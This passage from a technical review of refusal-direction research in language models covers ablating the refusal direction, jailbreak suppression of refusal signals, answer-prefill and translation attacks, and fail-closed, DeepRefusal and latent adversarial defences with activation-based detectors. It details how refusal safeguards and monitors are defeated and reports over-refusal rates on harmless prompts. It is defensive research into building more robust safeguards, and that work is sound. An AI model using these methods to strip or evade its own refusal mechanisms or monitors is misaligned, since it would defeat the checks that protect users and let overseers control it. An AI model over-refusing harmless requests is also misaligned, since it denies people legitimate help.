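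### Why the number of heads drops out

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the amount of a late-layer vector x along the refusal direction r̂ is a sum too. With N heads and a starting vector x_0, it is

r̂ᵀx = r̂ᵀx_0 + (r̂ᵀO_1 + … + r̂ᵀO_N) + (the same for the feed-forward blocks)

Now subtract the part of x that lies along r̂, as Arditi and colleagues do. Because r̂ has length 1, r̂ᵀr̂ = 1, and the amount left along r̂ is

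r̂ᵀ(x − r̂ r̂ᵀx) = r̂ᵀx − (r̂ᵀr̂)(r̂ᵀx) = 0

The result doesn't depend on N. In the hypothetical model with a refusal signal of 100, the projection lowers the signal to 0 whether 8 or 200 heads supply it, without switching off any heads.

The projection doesn't change what the heads write in other directions. If later components can produce a refusal from that, the model will still refuse. So the algebra shows what would happen if refusal depended entirely on one direction, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

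### Removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction stops many refusals in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction changed scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths by at most 1.5 points in the largest model of each family, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

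The Llama-2 models were a partial exception. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction from Llama-2-7B gave an attack success rate of 79.9% without the developer's system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For Llama-2-70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that its wording doesn't fully explain the difference. These models may have another route to refusal that the system prompt helps activate.

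Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the removal on four models with 200 harmful requests. Attack success rose from 1.0% to 66.5% in Llama-2-7B, from 2.5% to 92.0% in Llama-3-8B, from 2.0% to 91.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 1.5% to 60.0% in Gemma-2-9B. They call such models "fail-open" because losing one part of the refusal mechanism makes them comply.

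None of this shows how many heads were writing along the direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured both the heads' contributions to refusal and the effect of removing one direction in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from Ai2. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured effect on the refusal decision, the top ten accounted for 45%, and reaching 80% took 67 heads. Yet removing one direction lowered the refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero. This is the closest thing to a direct demonstration that many heads can share one point of failure, although the refusal rate was low to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove.

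### Do jailbreaks lower the same signal?

Someone typing a prompt can't project a direction out of the model, so these results matter for jailbreaks only if a prompt can do something similar. Coalson and Hong tried six kinds of attack and measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction:

cos(x, r̂) = r̂ᵀx / ‖x‖

All six attacks lowered the cosine substantially, by up to 83%. The refusal signal itself may have fallen by less, because the cosine also falls when a prompt adds a lot in other directions and so increases ‖x‖. But the model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so the cosine may matter more than the raw size of the refusal signal.

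Coalson and Hong also tried restoring the refusal direction during an attack on a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training, which used the kind of recovery examples that Qi and colleagues introduced. The attack, which disguises a request by rearranging its words, still succeeded 82.0% of the time and suppressed activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored the direction while the model wrote its answer, the attack never succeeded. When they used a random vector of the same length instead, it succeeded 80.0% of the time.

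The random vector rules out that any disturbance would have stopped the attack. But adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, such as a question about yoga. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can still produce refusal during a jailbreak, but not that the attack worked by suppressing it. It would help to restore the direction on harmless requests with the same disguise, because if the model refused those too, it would be refusing everything. The test also covers only one attack on one model.

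The evidence is mixed on how general the suppression is. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two directions in Llama-3.1-8B during successful attacks, one for refusal and one for the harmfulness of the request. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. Having another language model reword the request suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active.

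That third attack is one of the six that reduced activation along the refusal direction in Coalson and Hong's models. The two results may differ because of the models or because of the measurements, since Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers while Chua and colleagues concentrated on one late layer. If the refusal direction stays active in some successful jailbreaks, suppressing it is a common way to defeat refusal but not the only one.

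### Several directions, each of them necessary

The strongest challenge to the single-direction account comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They start from a random direction and adjust it by gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages. They train the direction so that adding more of it makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

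They then looked for whole sets of such directions. The search finds perpendicular vectors b_1, …, b_N for which every combination

r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions worked less reliably as the cones gained dimensions, but this decline was slower in the larger Qwen models.

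The second requirement is that removing a direction by itself stops the model from refusing. If the directions backed one another up, removing one would make no difference. So to the extent that the search succeeds, each direction it finds is a single point of failure, and the cone's five dimensions don't act as five layers of protection.

We can't tell whether refusal directions are redundant just by counting them. Suppose two perpendicular directions each carry 50 units of refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total is at least 60. Removing either direction leaves 50, so the model answers. If the threshold were 40, the same two directions would be redundant, because either would be enough by itself.

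#### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

Within a single layer, removing a direction v of length 1 doesn't change the amount along a perpendicular direction r:

rᵀ(x − v vᵀx) = rᵀx − (rᵀv)(vᵀx) = rᵀx

However, the next layer takes the altered vector as its input, so it may write less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. This is closer to a cascading failure than a common-cause failure, because losing one direction weakens the other.

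They therefore proposed a stricter condition, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the residual stream's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They penalised any such change and found several directions that approximately met the condition and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect. Removing more of these directions together from Gemma-2-2B raised attack success further, and removing four or more raised it above the rate for removing the standard direction. Removing several standard directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that refusal has partly separate contributors.

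Even so, a separate contributor to refusal is not necessarily a backup. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the standard direction barely changes how strongly the first independent direction is expressed. Yet when Coalson and Hong removed the standard direction from this model, attack success reached 91.0%, even though the independent direction was presumably still active at nearly its usual strength. Removing only the independent direction gave an attack success rate of roughly 36%, so the rest of the model still refused most requests.

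Prompts can also suppress the independent direction. Wollschläger and colleagues ran an automated search for attack strings that lower it. The strings they found reduced it greatly and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction outright. Representational independence therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction stays independent when an attacker chooses the prompt.

#### Different kinds of refusal

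The eleven directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* come from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests and of questions that lack necessary details. The directions overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 for most pairs. Adding any of them made three models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusals.

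Removing one of these directions reversed less than a fifth of the refusals of harmful requests in 26 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. But removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven kinds reversed 87.1% in Qwen-7B, 69.5% in Llama-3-8B and 81.1% in Gemma-2-9B. A badly chosen direction can thus make refusal look more redundant than it is, because a model that still refuses after its removal may depend on another direction that the researcher didn't find.

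### Recognising harm and refusing are different jobs

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, instead distinguish a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. They take the first from the last token of the user's request and the second from the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the request.

A post about the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, describes a test meant to distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. The researchers follow a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tends to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly leaves it at "No". They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement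 of the request and the refusal direction doesn't.

The second half of that conclusion is less secure, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction might keep the answer at "No" by promoting that word, whether or not the judgement changes. The change to "Certainly" doesn't have this problem, but its strength varies between models. In similar tests, Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial effect of 23% disappeared under a stricter control.

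Even if harmfulness and refusal are separate, they seem to work in series, so neither would back up the other. A working smoke detector doesn't put out a fire if the sprinkler has failed. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that reduce the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If two stages each work 90% of the time, independently of each other, both work only 81% of the time. With two redundant parts of the same quality, at least one would work 99% of the time.

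Translation seems to cause a similar break between the stages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful requests into 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of them in languages with the most training data, such as Spanish, and over 70% in the two groups of languages with the least. For most languages, a simple classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's residual stream. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the model often represents the harm, but too little of that signal lies along the refusal direction. In the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba, the harmfulness signal nearly disappears in late layers. The researchers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which can overstate the danger of an attack but suits a study of refusal.

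A model can also hold relevant knowledge that barely influences refusal. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's internal activity between matched requests to see which ones affected the outcome. Refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while the model's moral judgements drew on much more of its moral knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal also drew on that wider knowledge.

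### Larger models and reasoning models

The evidence for large models is limited. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters but warned that their findings might not extend to leading proprietary systems. The more robust cones in larger Qwen models suggest that refusal occupies more directions as models grow. As with the two directions of 50 units, this needn't mean that refusal has more backups.

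*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports no single refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its best direction scored 0.727 at predicting whether the model would refuse, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wollschläger and colleagues did find directions that controlled refusal in small Qwen2.5 models. The two results can both be right, because Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that change the model's decision, while the 0.727 score measures how well a direction predicts it.

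The text that reasoning models write before answering may also act as a backup. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and subtracted the refusal direction at one layer under different conditions. The table gives the best result over the layers they tried.

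| Reasoning text | Refusal direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Normal | 0% |
| Original, held fixed | Subtracted | 39% |
| None | Subtracted | 70% |
| Rewritten during the subtraction | Subtracted | 94% |
| Rewritten during the subtraction | Normal again | 48% |

With the original reasoning held fixed, the model kept refusing 61% of the requests, compared with 30% when it had no reasoning text. Once written, the text therefore provides some backup against a change to the activations. But the model writes that text using the same residual stream, so a change made during reasoning can affect both the activations and the text. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the direction while the model was reasoning, the text stopped supporting refusal as well, and only 6% of refusals survived.

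Attackers can also exploit the written reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson supplied the opening of the reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Openings that argued a harmful request was acceptable reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and openings that argued a harmless request was harmful produced refusals in 7 of 7 cases. These samples are small, and Yang and colleagues tested only one model, so it is too early to say how much protection written reasoning gives.

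### What this means for head dropout

Huang and colleagues' projection score can show that more heads write along the refusal direction r̂ after head dropout, but not whether any heads support refusal in another way. A head that supported refusal only through a direction perpendicular to r̂ would score zero, even though it could keep the model refusing if refusal along r̂ failed.

Zeroing more and more heads doesn't settle the question either. If 200 heads all write along r̂, the model can lose many of them and still refuse, even though refusal depends on that one direction. We would expect the flatter ablation curves seen after training whether the heads share one route or use several.

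The obvious test is to recompute the refusal direction in a model trained with head dropout, remove it, and count how often the model still refuses. The same test on Xie and colleagues' neuron method gave opposite results in two models, so spreading refusal over many parts doesn't by itself determine whether a model still refuses after the direction is removed.

A good result would also need a control for extra refusal training. Coalson and Hong removed the standard direction from versions of their four models that had refusal training on recovery examples but no head dropout. The last two columns give the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that the models answered with the direction in place.

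| Model | Attack success after removal: original | Attack success after removal: extra refusal training | Suspicious-sounding questions answered: original | Suspicious-sounding questions answered: extra refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.5% | 1.0% | 72% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.0% | 2.0% | 98% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.0% | 1.5% | 98% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 42.5% | 100% | 100% |

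Refusal training alone was enough for three of the models to keep refusing after the direction was removed. Those models also began to refuse most of the suspicious-sounding questions, though they still answered about 97% of ordinary requests. They may have developed another way to refuse, or they may simply refuse at the slightest sign of harm. Gemma-2-9B didn't become stricter and still depended heavily on the one direction.

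To test whether head dropout adds redundancy, a researcher would need to retrain two models, one with dropout and one without, remove the refusal direction from both, and test them on harmful and harmless requests. If only the dropout model still refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, it would have gained a route to refusal that doesn't pass through the removed direction. The researcher could then search for a new direction that defeats refusal in the altered model, to find out how hard that route is to remove.

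## Can a model be given safeguards that fail separately?

Coalson and Hong search during training, rather than afterwards, for directions that defeat refusal. Whenever they find one, they retrain the model to refuse without it and search again. Yin and colleagues leave refusal as it is and add a detector using signals that survive a jailbreak. Both methods try to make the safeguards diverse, so the main test for each is whether the new safeguard fails on different inputs from the old one.

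### Fail-closed alignment

A safeguard fails open if it stops protecting when part of it breaks, and fails closed if it keeps blocking. An electromagnetic door lock fails open because a power cut releases the door, while a lock that needs power to open fails closed. Coalson and Hong propose "fail-closed alignment" as an alternative to ordinary refusal, which fails open.

The name "fail-closed" is slightly misleading. The Swedish railway signals turned red whenever the two programs disagreed, but a fail-closed model has no such default. It has several ways to produce a refusal, which an engineer would call redundancy, and it still answers if an input defeats all of them.

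Training runs for ten rounds. In round k, the researchers

1. find a direction r_k whose removal stops the current model from refusing, by starting from the difference between average vectors and adjusting it with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method;
2. remove r_k and every earlier direction from the residual stream, at all layers and tokens, whenever the model processes a harmful request;
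3. retrain the model to refuse harmful requests in that condition and to answer harmless ones as it did originally.

The directions can overlap, so subtracting the part of x along each one separately would remove some of it twice. Suppose r_1 = (1, 0, 0), r_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (5, 0, 2). The amounts along the two directions are 5 and 3, and subtracting both gives (5, 0, 2) − 5 × (1, 0, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1.8, −2.4, 2), which now points against refusal. Coalson and Hong avoid this by replacing r_1, …, r_k with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space. With these as the columns of a matrix Q_k, the removal is

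x′ = x − Q_k Q_kᵀ x

In the example, the perpendicular vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and x′ = (0, 0, 2), which has no remaining component along either direction. With only one direction, this is the formula Arditi and colleagues used.

The training minimises the sum of two losses. For a harmful request x with recorded refusal y, the first is

L_harmful = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t, with r_1, …, r_k removed)

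Here y_t is token t of the reply, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. For harmless requests nothing is removed, and the second loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions, π_0, and the current model's:

L_harmless = Σ_t KL(π_0 ‖ π)

When Coalson and Hong left out the second loss, Gemma-2-2B answered only 40.8% of harmless requests. Their training set has 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless questions that sound suspicious. In most cases, the recorded replies come from the original model. After ten rounds, Coalson and Hong keep the version that did best against jailbreaks on a separate set of requests.

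### Results against jailbreaks

The main test covers five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of jailbreak attack. Three of the attacks searched for new prompts against each retrained model, so the doubt about replayed prompts in Huang and colleagues' study doesn't apply to them. The table gives averages over the five models and includes three other training methods for comparison.

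| Training method | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Ordinary requests answered | Suspicious-sounding questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Refusal fine-tuning on recovery examples | 11.1% | 96.8% | 58.8% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 94.2% | 59.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 94.0% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 97.5% | 79.6% |

Fail-closed alignment has the lowest attack success rate and the fewest unnecessary refusals of any method in the table. Its last two columns average to the 88.5% compliance rate that Coalson and Hong report, and no other method exceeds 77.8%. Some of this advantage may come from the training data, since the 200 suspicious-sounding questions come from the same benchmark as the 50 in the test. The high average attack success rate for recovery examples is largely due to Gemma-2-9B, where the rate fell only from 47.5%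 to 39.6%.

A persistent attacker has a higher success rate than these averages. Coalson and Hong tried an attack that makes thousands of random changes to each request until one works. It succeeded on 14% of requests against the fail-closed Llama-2-7B and 12% against the fail-closed Gemma-2-2B, still far below the 98% and 82% for the original models. Latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal protected Gemma-2-2B slightly better and Llama-2-7B worse.

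On Granite-4.1-8B, a model IBM released in 2026, DeepRefusal was harder to jailbreak than the fail-closed version (0.7% compared with 1.9%). But it answered only 64.9% of harmless requests on the combined measure, while the fail-closed version answered 99.8%.

### Removing all ten directions

To test whether the directions back one another up, Coalson and Hong trained a second version of Llama-3-8B. In each round they removed only the newest direction, so the model could go back to using earlier ones. They then removed the directions one after another from both finished models. With all ten gone, attack success was 1% in the fail-closed model and 97% in the second version.

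Adding directions one at a time to harmless requests made the two models look much more alike. In each model, five of the ten directions caused it to refuse more than 20% of the requests. Both models therefore had several directions that could trigger refusal, but only the fail-closed model could refuse without them. This is further evidence that counting refusal directions doesn't show how much redundancy a model has.

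The 1% result is impressive, but the test closely resembles the training, because by the tenth round the model is being trained to refuse with these same ten directions removed. A harder test is to search the finished model for a new direction. When Coalson and Hong removed a direction found by gradient descent, attack success was 17.0% in Llama-3-8B and no more than 1.5% in three other models. Removing a direction calculated from averages had almost no effect in any of the four. Llama-3-8B therefore still has a direction whose removal defeats some refusals, though far fewer than before training, when attack success was 93.0%.

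The ten directions also don't amount to ten working safeguards, because directions six to ten had a cosine similarity of about zero with the model's activations on every type of prompt. Removing those five therefore takes away very little. If the model still refuses when all ten are gone, the refusals must come from something else. Coalson and Hong suspect a nonlinear mechanism that a search for directions can't find. Nobody knows whether the source of these refusals has a single weak point.

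Redundancy also increased among the neurons. Coalson and Hong pruned neurons that respond to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. In three of the four original models, attack success reached 85% before accuracy on ordinary tasks had fallen by 8%. In the fail-closed models, accuracy fell by about 19% before attack success reached that level, so an attacker who uses this method on them ends up with a less capable model.

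None of these removal tests involves a jailbreak. The best evidence that the extra redundancy helps against prompts comes from Gemma-2-2B, which Coalson and Hong also trained both ways. Averaged over four attacks, the version with only the newest direction removed was five times as easy to jailbreak as the other, and it answered about as many harmless requests. Both versions had the same training data, so the difference probably comes from keeping the earlier directions removed. This is a much better control than Huang and colleagues had for head dropout. However, the comparison covers only one model, and no version was trained for ten rounds with nothing removed, so we can't tell how much of the total improvement comes from refusal training alone.

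### Jailbreaks still weaken the directions together

In the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, the first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones. Coalson and Hong again used cosine similarity to measure how much jailbreaks reduced this activity.

| Attack | Fall in directions 1 and 2 | Fall in directions 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| String search | 10–15% | 10–15% |
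| Evolved prompts, and prompts refined by another model | 53–58% | 25–45% |

The attacks reduce all five directions but leave a substantial part of each. This description is more accurate than the paper's conclusion that no attack suppresses all the directions at once. The directions still share a cause of failure, although it affects them unevenly.

Refusal may survive an attack that partly weakens all five directions. Suppose each direction carries 20 units of refusal signal, and the model refuses if the total is at least 40. An attack that cuts two directions by 55% and the other three by 35% leaves 2 × 9 + 3 × 13 = 57 units, so the model still refuses. If one direction carried all 100 units and an attack cut it by 83%, the largest fall that Coalson and Hong saw in ordinary models, only 17 units would remain and the model would not refuse.

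The attacks searched for prompts that produce harmful answers, and none of them tried to lower all five directions. Wollschläger and colleagues did search for prompts that lower a single direction, and this worked on about a third of requests. The obvious next test would be to repeat the search against all five at once. If the best prompt could cut each by more than 60%, the model in the example would answer.

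### Is redundancy the reason the jailbreaks fail?

Latent adversarial training achieved nearly the same resistance to jailbreaks as fail-closed alignment, without trying to create separate routes to refusal. It searches for changes to a model's internal activations that make it produce harmful answers, then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. Because of this search, each training step takes about five times as much computation as in fail-closed alignment.

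Latent adversarial training had an average attack success rate of 2.08%, against 1.64% for fail-closed alignment. Coalson and Hong repeatedly resampled the test prompts to estimate how much of this gap could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.89 points in favour of fail-closed alignment to almost zero, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, which is weak evidence of a small advantage. The calculation also holds the models and attacks fixed, so we can't infer from it which method would do better on other models or attacks. Latent adversarial training did better on the two largest models and worse on the other three.

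If jailbreaks failed mainly because of redundant directions, a model that depends on one direction should be easy to jailbreak. The table compares the two methods on this point. "Removal" is attack success after removing a refusal direction calculated from averages, and "jailbreaks" is average attack success over the six attacks.

| Model | Latent adversarial: removal | Latent adversarial: jailbreaks | Fail-closed: removal | Fail-closed: jailbreaks |
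|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

After latent adversarial training, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B still depended heavily on one direction, but jailbreaks rarely worked on them. A model can therefore resist these attacks without redundant directions. The training may make refusal harder to suppress, or it may make the model refuse on a weaker signal. The second explanation would fit the fact that these models refused many suspicious-sounding questions.

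Redundant directions aren't sufficient either. In the fail-closed version of Gemma-2-9B, removing a direction had no effect, however the researchers found it. But an attack that disguises requests by rearranging their words still succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% on the original model. The same attack never worked after latent adversarial training or DeepRefusal. Coalson and Hong suggest that Gemma-2-9B may be unusually good at decoding the disguised requests, although they note that the larger Qwen2.5-14B was much less vulnerable.

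The causal explanation is therefore only partly right. Removing several directions during training seems to make jailbreaks harder, judging by the controlled comparison on Gemma-2-2B. But how well a model withstands the removal of a direction poorly predicts how well it will resist any particular attack, and other kinds of training can produce similar results.

### Each kind of training covers a different failure

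Fail-closed alignment is weakest when an attacker supplies the first words of the answer. Coalson and Hong found that this attack succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time against the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, depending on how many words they supplied. For Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate never exceeded 5.5%. They didn't train the models on this attack, and they suggest that some models may need to be.

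The reason is clearer from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which introduced DeepRefusal. (This is a different team from the one behind Distributed Safety Alignment.) DeepRefusal also trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction, but it uses one fixed direction and removes it at random:

x′ = x − Q M r̂ r̂ᵀx

At each training step, Q is 1 for about half of the layers and 0 for the rest. In the layers where Q is 1, M is 1 for about half of the tokens, so the direction is missing from about a quarter of all layer and token positions. The training data also includes recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues.

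The study tested these two ingredients separately on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the attack success rate for two attacks.

| Training | Refusal direction removed | Start of the answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Recovery examples only | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Random removal only | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.0% | 0.0% |

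DeepRefusal combines two kinds of training, each of which protects almost completely against the failure it imitates but gives little protection against the other. The 83.7% rate for random removal is also very close to the rates for the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, which also had no recovery examples. The combination is closer to diversity, in Littlewood and Miller's sense, than ten directions that all come from the same search.

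Combining two known failures doesn't protect against a third. An attack that hides requests in computer code succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B with DeepRefusal, which stopped nearly all the other attacks. The same attack almost never worked on the three other models with DeepRefusal.

More removal during training also makes the model refuse more harmless prompts. In Llama-3-8B, raising the removal probability for both layers and tokens from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced attack success after removal from 73.5% to 3.3%, but increased refusals of harmless test prompts from 23.5% to 28.5%. At a probability of 1, the model refused 49.5% of these prompts.

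*Beyond Surface Alignment* also describes a version that recalculated the refusal direction during training. It did much worse, with attacks succeeding 75.8% of the time after the refusal direction was removed. The paper attributes this to instability in the recalculated directions. Coalson and Hong's control suggests another possibility, that the model learned to switch between routes because training never blocked the old and new ones together.

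The two studies report different levels of protection from the simpler methods. When a direction was removed from Llama-3-8B trained with recovery examples, attacks succeeded 77.7% of the time in *Beyond Surface Alignment* and 2.0% of the time in Coalson and Hong's study. The rates were 91.0% and 51.5% for latent adversarial training, and 0.2% and 16.0% for DeepRefusal. The amount of training is a likely reason for the first gap. *Beyond Surface Alignment* made one pass through its data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while the model in Coalson and Hong's study had changed enough to refuse most suspicious-sounding questions. Knowing which training method was used is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will keep refusing after a direction is removed.

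### A detector for signals that survive

In Yin and colleagues' study, most heads that respond to harm stayed stable or became more active during successful jailbreaks. The detector they built from this finding runs before the model starts to answer. It takes the output of each component at the end of the request and measures its projection s on the refusal direction. It then compares s with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the same measurement on harmless requests:

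z = (s − μ) / σ

A component with z = 3 is three standard deviations above its usual level on harmless requests. The detector considers only components whose scores on harmful and harmless examples overlap by less than 0.3. It averages the m highest values of z among these and flags the request if the average exceeds a threshold.

Averaging only the highest scores can protect the detector against a jailbreak that suppresses some components better than adding up all the scores does. Suppose ten components each score 3 on a plain harmful request, and a jailbreak lowers four of them to −5. The total falls from 30 to −2, but the average of the top five is still 3. If the jailbreak instead lowered all ten to 1, the average of the top five would also fall to 1, so this method doesn't protect against an attack that weakens every component.

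How much this helps depends on m, the number of components averaged. The version for Gemma-2-27B averages the top 38 of 952 candidates, so an attacker would have to lower almost all of the candidates. The version for Llama-3-8B averages 875 of 1,055, so suppressed components can still lower its score.

Yin and colleagues call the detector training-free because it doesn't change any weights, but they needed labelled examples to choose the components, the value of m and the threshold. They tested the detector on ten sets of prompts using the macro-F1 score, which combines accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts and is 1 for a perfect detector. The table compares the detector with Llama-3-8B's own refusals and with WildGuard, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text.

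| Test set | Llama-3-8B's own refusals | Detector in Llama-3-8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench (disguised requests) | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.978 |
| HarmBench (disguised requests) | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.922 |
| ToxicChat (real conversations) | 0.584 | 0.804 | 0.707 |
| All ten sets, weighted by size | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.880 |

The detector beats the model's own refusals on every row, so the model's activations contain information about harm that doesn't affect whether it refuses. The detector's overall lead over WildGuard is tiny and depends on ToxicChat. WildGuard does better on all three sets of disguised requests, which are the relevant ones for jailbreaks.

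The results also vary between models. In Llama-2-7B, the detector's overall score was 0.752, and on the disguised HarmBench requests it did worse than the model's own refusals (0.797 compared with 0.832). In Gemma-2-2B, the detector raised the score on SALAD-Bench from 0.270 to 0.976. That looks like the best result in the study, but it is hard to interpret because the starting score is oddly low. Half of the prompts are harmless, so a model that never refused would score 0.333. To score 0.270, Gemma-2-2B must have refused a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

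On Qwen-7B, the detector scored 0.856 and outscored two other methods that need no training. GradientCuff, which examines how a model's tendency to refuse changes under small disturbances, scored 0.741, and a method that uses activations to decide when to push the model towards refusal scored 0.611.

False alarms are a more serious problem. On the hard subset of *OR-Bench*, the detector in Llama-3-8B passed only 41.8% of the harmless prompts. This was better than the model's own 32.9% and GradientCuff's 5.3%, but a developer who blocked every flagged prompt would still reject more than half of these harmless ones.

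In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report a similar trade-off for detectors made from individual neurons. These detectors usually found harmful text better than keyword search did, but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Avoiding training makes a detector easier to build but usually less accurate.

### Does the detector fail when refusal fails?

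The detector and the refusal mechanism depend on the same prompt, the same layers and, in this design, the same refusal direction. If an attack lowers most components' output along that direction, as in Coalson and Hong's measurements, it weakens refusal and also lowers the detector's score.

These safeguards would also fail together on requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful, because a detector can't recover information that the model never extracted from the prompt. Ifebi and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal nearly disappeared in late layers for languages with little training data. Chua and colleagues found that hiding a request in computer code suppressed both the refusal direction and the harmfulness direction.

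The detector should help most when the model classifies a request as harmful but answers it anyway. This can happen when an attacker supplies the start of the answer. Those words can't change the detector's score because they come after the point where it takes its reading. The detector could cover the main weakness of the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, although nobody has tested the combination. It wouldn't protect against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they can leave the detector out.

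How much a second safeguard adds depends on how often it fails when the first one has failed. Suppose refusal fails on 2% of jailbreaks and the detector misses 10% of all jailbreaks. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.2%. If the detector misses half of the jailbreaks that defeat refusal, both fail on 1%, five times as many. The macro-F1 scores don't measure this overlap because they include requests that the model would have refused anyway.

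Yin and colleagues' data could be used for a first estimate of the conditional failure rate, which is how often the detector fails when refusal has failed. The jailbreaks they collected for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B all defeated refusal, so the rate would be the share of them that the detector misses. The detector's threshold would need to be chosen on other prompts first. A stronger test would search for prompts that get both a harmful answer and a low detector score. Yin and colleagues report no attack aimed at the detector. An attack by He and colleagues on three image detectors succeeded because it searched for images that fooled all three at once.

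A separate model such as WildGuard has its own weights and internal directions, so suppressing the chat model's refusal direction doesn't directly affect it. But it still receives the same prompt and may have learned from similar data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' results suggest that classifiers trained on labels from one source can share many weaknesses even if their architectures differ. A monitor that checks the finished answer can also detect harmful instructions even if the request was disguised. Each of these differences removes a possible shared cause of failure, but none guarantees independence.

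### How developers use activation monitors

Developers can read all the activations of their own models, so the need for internal access matters less to them than to outside researchers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system whose first layer is probes, which are classifiers that read activations. The later layers are a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The system looks mainly for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents, not for jailbreaks, but it has the same purpose as other sets of diverse safeguards. If one prompt or one habit of the model defeats the probes, another layer may still detect what the agent does.

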